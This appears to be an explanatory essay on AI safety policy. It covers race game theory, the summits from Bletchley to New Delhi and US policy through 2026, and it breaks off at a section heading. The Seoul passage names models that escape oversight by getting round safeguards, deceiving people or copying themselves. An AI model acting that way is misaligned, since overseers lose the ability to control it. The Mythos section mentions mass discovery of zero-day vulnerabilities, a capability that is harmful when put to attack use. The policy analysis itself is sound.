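# Whether governments will commit to AI safety, and the political obstacles to safety regulation

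## What commitment to AI safety means, and why governments might hold back

AI safety policy is what governments do to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It became a field of its own in 2023, in the months after the chatbot ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. That November, ministers and officials from more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. Many governments have since declared that advanced AI should be safe, but fewer have required anyone to make it safe.

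### Terms and steps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Because that standard keeps changing, lawmakers instead use proxies such as the computing power used in training, the cost of training, the developer's revenue, or results on capability tests. These proxies become outdated too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an estimate that training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 by 2022. A law written in 2020 to cover models that cost $4.6 million or more to train would have missed equally capable models trained at the 2022 cost.

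AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them and their use in mass-casualty or large cyber attacks. AI security, the term several governments now prefer, is narrower and means protecting the state and its infrastructure from criminals and adversaries who use or steal AI. The two overlap a good deal, since a rule against the theft of a model serves both. But only safety covers a system that does damage against its developer's wishes with no adversary involved, so a government can do a lot about security without addressing that risk.

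Governments also differ in how firmly they commit themselves. Five steps, each with an example, make the differences easier to compare:

1. Statement: in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Public institution: Britain set up an AI Safety Institute the same month to test advanced models, without giving it power to block them.
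3. Voluntary agreement with companies: in July 2023 the Biden White House obtained a promise from leading AI companies to test their models before release.
4. Binding duty: the European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks.
5. Enforcement that costs the government something: Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months while they carried out a security assessment.

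The scale, which was devised for this comparison and not taken from the literature, orders the steps by what a government gives up. A minister can drop a statement without giving anything up, whereas repealing a law requires the legislature to act, and enforcement may hurt a company the government wants to succeed. Governments can take the steps in any order, and they may take a high step for reasons other than safety. China's assessments cover political content as well as security, so the ERNIE Bot delay is better evidence that Beijing will slow a national champion than that it will do so for safety as defined here.

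### The race argument

The most common reason for stopping at weaker commitments is the race argument, that a country that regulates AI for safety will lose its lead to a rival that does not. US Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, contrasted out-innovating China with "European-style regulations", and Vice President Vance made a similar case in Paris that February. Companies use the argument too. Abiri collects their March 2025 submissions to the White House, including one in which OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Even Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic and one of the executives most vocal about AI's dangers, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in US development would hand power to adversaries.

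A small game in which two countries each choose to regulate or to race shows what the argument requires. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better. In the right-hand column, each country that races also imposes an expected loss x on both countries, because an AI disaster in one would also harm the other.

| Situation | Payoffs, no shared risk | Payoffs, loss x from each racer |
| --- | --- | --- |
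| Both regulate | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 4 − x for the racer, 1 − x for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 − 2x each |

Without shared risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival regulates, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they both regulated. The race argument in its pure form is this prisoner's dilemma.

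With the loss x from each government that races included, regulating brings 3 and racing 4 − x against a rival that regulates. Against a rival that races, regulating brings 1 − x and racing 2 − 2x. In both cases regulating is better once x is above 1, so a government that believes the risk is that large should regulate even if its rival doesn't. A government's beliefs about the risk matter as much as the rivalry, and two governments in the same race can reasonably act differently because their beliefs differ.

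Below the threshold, though, governments still race even if they take the danger fairly seriously. At x = 0.9, each government does better by racing, and they end up with 0.2 each when they could have had 3.

A government that accepts a high x can still reply, "They will build it anyway." Suppose the first country to race imposes a loss of 2 on both countries, and the second adds only 0.5 to that loss. If the rival regulates, regulating is still better (3 against 2). If the rival races, racing is now better (−0.5 against −1). Each country then wants to do whatever the other does, so both need a way to check the other's behaviour. The reply is a serious argument in this version but a poor one in the first. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much risk a second careless developer adds.

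The game simplifies a great deal. It has no verification, so a country can't learn whether its rival is keeping an agreement. The two countries start level, but real countries have unequal chips, money and talent, and one that is far behind may gain little by racing. The value of x is known in the game, but officials in the same government disagree about it by large factors. The game also assumes that regulating slows a country down.

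*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same problem more fully, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

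The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this it runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), which leaves a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Armstrong and his co-authors solve two other cases as well, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which all capabilities are public. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

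| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

More enmity between teams always raises the danger, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, making capabilities public can also raise it, because a leader who knows the second team is close has a reason to cut precautions. A higher μ, meaning that skill counts for more than risk-taking, lowers the danger in every case. The paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

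The second row is the most relevant to governments. An official who says that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe is describing e = 1, and whoever believes this will rationally accept far more risk than someone who puts e at one half. The teams in this model are careless even though they know exactly how dangerous their carelessness is. So a government that considers the risk high may still accept it if it also considers the harm from losing high. These results depend on the model's assumptions, however. Armstrong and colleagues model development teams rather than states, include no regulator who could punish a low s, and assume a trade-off between precaution and speed.

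### Does deregulation buy security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes that trade-off. He calls the policy based on the race argument, which is to win first and fix the problems later, the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules really slow developers down, and arriving first brings more security than careless development destroys. He thinks all three are false, though one being false would be enough to defeat the case for the policy.

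His best figures on whether a lead in AI lasts come from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from anonymous models, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and drew $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

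These numbers stop in early 2025, so they cannot settle who leads in late 2026. When the best models of both countries approach full marks on an exam, the gap in their scores has to shrink, whether or not the gap in their abilities does. Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, which many believers in the race expect. Fast diffusion also weakens his own position, because if Chinese developers match American ones within months, American rules alone postpone a dangerous capability by only about as long.

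His evidence that rules impose little burden comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a supervised trial for new products, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it fees from industry and fixed deadlines. Neither case compares regulation with no regulation. A sandbox is a lighter form of the ordinary process, and the drug figures mainly suggest that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one. His evidence from China is mixed. He cites ERNIE Bot's six-month delay as proof that China does regulate AI, but also reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Depending on how ready the regulator is, review before release may take anywhere from weeks to half a year, which is a long time in this industry.

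He argues the third premise best, though his support for it is uneven. His near-term examples are largely about disinformation, which falls outside AI safety in the sense used here. He has a better case on biology. If language models help non-experts through the steps of making a pathogen, then screening orders for synthetic DNA protects a country against misuse of any model, including foreign ones, and abolishing the screening would not help it win an AI race. His long-term argument is that nobody could recall a powerful system that had escaped control, so the precautions have to come first. That follows if such systems are likely, a claim for which he relies on forecasts and on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He is also careless in places, writing for example that the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of Meta's Llama-3 leaked within days, when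 the news report he cites dates from March 2023 and concerns the first LLaMA.

So the race argument does not justify general deregulation, because some safety rules slow developers only a little and protect against harm from any country's AI. The argument still has some merit against rules that would delay a domestic developer for months and do nothing about a foreign one.

### Obstacles at home

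A government that rejected the race argument would still face voters and lobbies. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. James Q. Wilson applied the idea to regulation in 1980, sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread out. Frontier safety rules put the costs on a handful of rich companies and spread the benefits over everybody, including foreigners and people not yet born. Wilson thought such laws were hard to pass unless a political entrepreneur stirred up the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s.

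The theory mostly fits AI, but the companies don't all want the same thing, which leaves politicians more room to act than a united industry would. Abiri records that in the March 2025 consultation, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership. Anthropic asked the government to build its capacity to test powerful models, and also to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

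Voters may reward governments for responding to disasters but not for preparing for them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the vote for the president's party in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control, and controlled for lasting differences between counties and the national mood in each year. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points. They detected no gain from preparedness spending, although they estimate that each dollar of it saves about $15 in later damage. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

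Impatience doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes. Relief spending won votes only where it went directly to individuals, and money for shared purposes such as clearing debris had no measurable effect. AI safety looks badly placed to win votes, since nobody receives a payment and voters can't see a disaster that was prevented.

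In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would prioritize prevention over relief, while 20% would prioritize relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also favored prevention, and majority support held up after respondents read opposing arguments. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as those on other subjects. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, and that officials underestimate the demand for it and so don't publicize what they do.

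The two findings can both be true. People may want prevention but not know whom to credit for it, in which case it wins no votes. Either explanation gives politicians little electoral reason to work on prevention, but under the second they could gain support by making that work visible. Neither study concerns AI, and both deal with public spending, whereas companies are the first to pay for a safety rule. Still, the studies are a reason to expect weak electoral pressure for AI safety even where polls show wide support.

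Timing is a further difficulty. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains that governments could easily change the course of a young technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. An early rule may therefore aim at the wrong thing. By the time governments know the harm, industry and users depend on the technology, so change is expensive and those who have built on it will resist. Collingridge advised keeping early decisions easy to correct. For AI rules, this would favour thresholds that a regulator can revise and laws that come up for review.

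### The case against safety regulation

Apart from financial interest and worry about China, people can oppose safety regulation because the evidence for it is open to dispute. Much of that evidence consists of forecasts, scenarios and developers' own tests. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out biological attacks. Three years have now passed, and it is hard to say whether he was right, because the absence of a known attack doesn't refute a forecast about capability, and a company's own tests won't persuade someone who distrusts the company. This is a strong objection to a power to forbid models, but a much weaker one to a duty to test and report, since that would produce the evidence sceptics say is missing.

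Rules may also entrench the largest firms, because compliance has fixed costs that a company worth hundreds of billions can easily absorb. Abiri concedes this point, using the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 crash. The law was aimed at Wall Street, but he cites estimates that it added over $50 billion a year to the sector's costs and that 90% of small banks saw their compliance costs rise. Some of those banks stopped offering mortgages altogether. AI laws can include thresholds that exempt small developers, but this works only while frontier models remain expensive to train. The cost of training a model like GPT-3 has already fallen, which suggests that a given threshold may not work for long.

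Governments might also hold back because safety powers can be abused. An official who decides which models reach the public can favour friends, punish critics or demand changes to models for political reasons, and "safety" is vague enough to justify all of these. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, include both security assessments and a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". Narrow duties, published criteria and a right of appeal to a court reduce the risk in countries with independent courts, but they also make a regulator slower and less able to respond to dangers the rules don't list.

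Some critics of AI regulation argue that existing law is enough. Fraud, hacking and building biological weapons are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses, and victims can sue negligent manufacturers. This argument is strong when applied to ordinary harms, and new statutes often duplicate old ones, but it is weak when applied to catastrophes. Courts act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for an epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than the size of the harm warrants.

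### When governments act anyway

Governments do sometimes impose costs on powerful industries to secure benefits spread across many people, and political scientists have offered explanations of when this happens. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a "policy window" opens briefly when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. The standard example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after.

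On this view, the obstacles hold until something goes visibly wrong, and then a government may jump several steps at once. Birkland found, however, that events vary considerably in their effect, which depends largely on whether organised groups press for policy change. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending in a county rose with the damage it had suffered, but preparedness spending did not change significantly in response. Preparedness spending did grow after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but nearly all of the growth came through grants to fire departments that were mostly tied to terrorism. Excluding those grants, federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the next. A government shaken by an AI-assisted cyber attack might similarly spend heavily on defending its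 networks and do nothing about loss of control over AI.

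## The international summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

After the Bletchley meeting, governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and each time most of them endorsed a joint statement. The statements aren't binding, but they are useful evidence, because governments that won't name a danger in a joint statement are unlikely to cooperate in regulating it.

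### The four texts

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said this harm could come from people misusing the models or failing to control them, and they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to study the risks together, but each would write its own policies according to its "national circumstances". They agreed only to "encourage" developers to test their models for safety and to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. If a government did nothing after signing in November 2023, the other signatories could not prove that it had broken its word.

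The Seoul summit produced more detail. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers described two severe risks: a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that escapes human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to set thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This is the closest any summit text comes to a rule, because a later law or treaty could have used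 an agreed threshold to decide which models it covered. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as reproduced by Digital Watch, deals mainly with access to AI, market concentration, work and energy use. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention catastrophic harm or include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. According to the Law Gazette, 60 national governments, including China's, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States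 and Britain did not sign.

Both came back for New Delhi, where the text committed them to even less. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), neither "safety" nor "risk" appears, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments had called it "especially urgent" at Bletchley to deepen their understanding of the potential risks, but at New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The most concrete item on the subject is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practices that anyone may use but no one has to. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public, which seems fair.

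| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Gravest danger named | What governments planned to do about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or not | Joint research, separate national policies |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
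| Paris, 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and Britain | Harm to the integrity of information | Continue existing work |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None; "security aspects" | Take note of voluntary tools |

The second column doesn't necessarily show growing agreement. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the New Delhi text, but it contains little that any of them might have refused. The comparison with Bletchley isn't quite fair, because Britain had invited only a small group. But China stayed out of the text with the most specific account of the danger, which suggests a trade-off between how much a declaration contains and who will sign it.

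### What companies promised in Seoul

The most demanding document from the summits came from companies. On the first day in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai accepted these terms on severe risk the day before China's government declined to join the ministers' statement.

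Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and explain how it chose them. It would assess its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and check how close they came to a threshold. It would also apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting it better against theft. The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the risk remained above a threshold despite these safeguards.

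That last promise is stronger than any the governments made, but it has some large gaps. The companies set their own thresholds, and the text appoints nobody to check whether a model has crossed one. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details. They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a developer approaching its own threshold could arguably move it and still comply.

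The companies did reasonably well at publishing the frameworks they had promised. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first compared developers' policies after the summit, it found that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed ones of this kind. All three had published first versions before Seoul, so they were promising what they already did. The deadline seems to have prompted others to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released frameworks in the days before the Paris summit and xAI released a draft, though some of the sixteen companies missed the date. More companies also joined, and the British government added them to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the Paris summit opened.

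However, publishing a framework demands little of a company. If a developer held back a profitable model because its own framework required it, that would show that the commitments work. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case, since a company can delay a model for many reasons and need not disclose the real one. The Seoul commitments got more companies to write safety policies but did not give governments a way to find out whether the companies follow them.

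### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance addressed the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference. He then said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs.

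He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He said European rules already burdened small firms with compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users. He wanted international rules that foster the technology instead of strangling it, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments that tighten the screws on US technology companies. A European minister considering a strict safety rule now had to weigh a possible dispute with Washington as well as complaints from industry.

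Most reports picked up Vance's line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He qualified this by saying that his approach didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) reports in a sympathetic opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quotes him more fully, continuing with "But focus matters", and the focus was to be on opportunity.

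In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance also accused hostile states of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and spy services. He said his administration would block such efforts, "full stop". He warned other countries against cheap technology from such regimes, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. These dangers all come from adversaries, so they concern AI security rather than loss of control. He dismissed fears of job losses, saying that AI would never replace human beings.

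The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, was among the supporters who saw the speech as a change of direction. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. One of the academics in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* doubted Vance's concern for small companies, pointing out that he had once called for breaking up Google but now served in an administration that was signalling a retreat from antitrust enforcement. This is a reason to question his sincerity, but it doesn't refute his argument.

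The French hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title before Vance spoke, and *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) described discussion of AI risks there as sidelined. Vance's speech bluntly stated the shift away from safety that the agenda already implied, but it did not cause the change in the Paris text.

### Two refusals

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, though the speech suggests one. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentioned reports that American officials had questioned the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Those reports fit what happened a year later, when the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive".

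On its face, Britain wanted a more substantial declaration, whereas the United States wanted less in it. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street's spokesman denied that Britain was following the American lead, saying "This isn't about the US", and spoke of balancing opportunity and security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the two objections almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

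Some people found this hard to believe. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. His doubt looks stronger now that Britain has endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance than the Paris one and raises no hard question about national security. If the stated reasons had been decisive in 2025, they should have applied again in 2026. Perhaps ministers had stopped expecting much from summit texts, or perhaps they had not wanted to stand apart from either Europe or the new American administration but had to choose. The public record doesn't establish the reason, but it does show that a refusal to sign is weak evidence of a government's position on safety, and a signature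 may be even weaker evidence.

### What the hosts wanted

The government that hosts a summit drafts the agenda, and each host used it to pursue its own aims. France wanted investment, and on the eve of the Paris summit President Macron announced nearly 109 billion euros of private money for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* (2025). The organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender against the United States and China, according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". In his closing address he said that he too wanted to cut red tape, but insisted that people would not trust AI without some regulation. Because he was trying to attract data centres, he had little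 reason to spend the week discussing catastrophic risks.

India co-hosted the Paris summit and then held its own, which centred on development. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quoted its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, telling reporters that AI services should "reach everyone in society". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the hope that countries other than the two leading powers could share in the benefits. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported Vaishnaw's claim of more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, a figure that rests on his word.

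The companies' voluntary commitments changed with the agenda. In New Delhi, developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). These commitments are worthwhile for a country with as many languages as India, but they don't address severe risk.

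It would be unfair to say these interests corrupted the summits' original purpose, because most of the governments at the New Delhi summit have no frontier developer to regulate, and access to the technology is a more immediate problem for them than a loss of control in a Californian laboratory. Britain had its own interest too. Twycross wrote of wanting to "cement our position as one of the world's leaders in AI security", and hosting the first summit helped create that position.

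### Did safety disappear or move elsewhere?

On one reading of this history, governments warned about AI risks in 2023, then dropped the subject when they realized what they might have to give up. On another, summits were never the right place for safety work, and it moved to scientists and technical staff who could do it without ninety governments agreeing on the wording.

There is more evidence for the second reading than the declarations suggest. At Bletchley the governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and two lasting projects followed. One is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong, written by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before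 the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The review continued even though both of those later summits neglected safety.

The other project is the network of AI safety institutes. In Seoul, ten governments and the EU declared an ambition to build one, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported the agreement to launch it. The signatories said members might work together to share information about models and their limits, monitor incidents, and build common tests. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members also dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after the American and British institutes had each removed the word from their own titles. The new name describes a method without stating its purpose, although the change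 need not affect the work, and officials may have chosen a duller name to protect it.

The research half of the Seoul programme has continued in these two projects, but neither has an equivalent of the other half, in which governments would agree on how much risk was too much. The report assesses evidence and leaves policy recommendations to others. The institutes can develop a test for whether a model helps with a biological weapon, but they have no authority to decide what result should keep that model off the market. On the scale of commitment set out earlier, international cooperation has stayed at the level of public institutions, and the one attempt to prepare for a firmer commitment lapsed between Seoul and Paris.

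The race argument makes this gap more serious, since none of the four declarations gives rivals a way to check on each other. Checking would rely partly on common tests, but China was not a founding member of the network that works on them. The United States and China, the two countries that most need to check on each other, therefore do not both belong to it.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It joined the ministers' statement in Seoul and could put thresholds back on the agenda, though nothing obliges it to. The Bletchley and Seoul texts each referred to the next meeting, and the Seoul ministers set a specific piece of work to be delivered at the Paris summit. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention a next summit or leave any safety task for it to complete.

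## The White House and Executive Order 14409

When the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, no federal rule required American developers to test frontier models or tell the government about them. By the end of June, President Trump had signed an order inviting companies to submit new models for government review. His administration had also forced Anthropic to switch off two models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The main cause of the change was a single model that was very good at finding ways to break into computers.

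### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to imposing a federal safety duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. No known model had used that much computation by then. Officials could read the results but had no power under the order to stop a release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

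Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race for global dominance. It consisted mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, such as removing regulations that slow AI down, speeding up permits for data centres, enforcing chip export controls more strictly and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. It also addressed risk, recommending research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, government testing of frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But it did not bring back the reporting duty or put any other safety duty on frontier developers.

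The US AI Safety Institute tested advanced models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Its tasks changed less than his words suggest. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the examples. CAISI would also look for backdoors in adversaries' models and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The mission had moved from safety towards security, and CAISI would now also advocate for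 the industry it tests. Lutnick gave no staffing figures. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left in February.

The second renaming changed even less. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its mission statement stayed the same except that "SI" replaced "AI". The center has kept working, and in late November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft.

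### Why Mythos alarmed officials

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in the main operating systems and browsers. Such a model can help defenders repair these flaws, but attackers who get it first can use the flaws to break in. Anthropic therefore gave access to only about 50 organisations, including large technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their software.

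O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, used the model to search Microsoft products for flaws. The NSA's use of the model answered one of the sceptics' better objections, that the evidence of danger comes from developers' own tests, because officials could now test the model themselves, at least for cyber attacks.

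Mythos does not fit the theory of focusing events very well, because no disaster had happened. The government reacted to a demonstration of what a model could do. It probably helped that the likely victims included banks and the government itself, which are powerful and easy to identify, unlike the future victims of a loss of control.

The administration treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military make "all lawful use" of its models. That designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Platformer described one set of officials phasing out the company's models while another spread them through the government. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to about 120 companies. It cited security and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity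 to serve government users as well. Anthropic denied that it lacked the capacity.

Officials also disagreed about longer-term policy. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a struggle between the Commerce Department, which wanted to keep model testing at CAISI, and the intelligence agencies, which wanted to take it over. Bessent meanwhile led much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

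An early draft of the executive order reportedly made testing mandatory, but by May the White House had settled on a voluntary process. Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed that spring to give CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024.

### The cancelled signing

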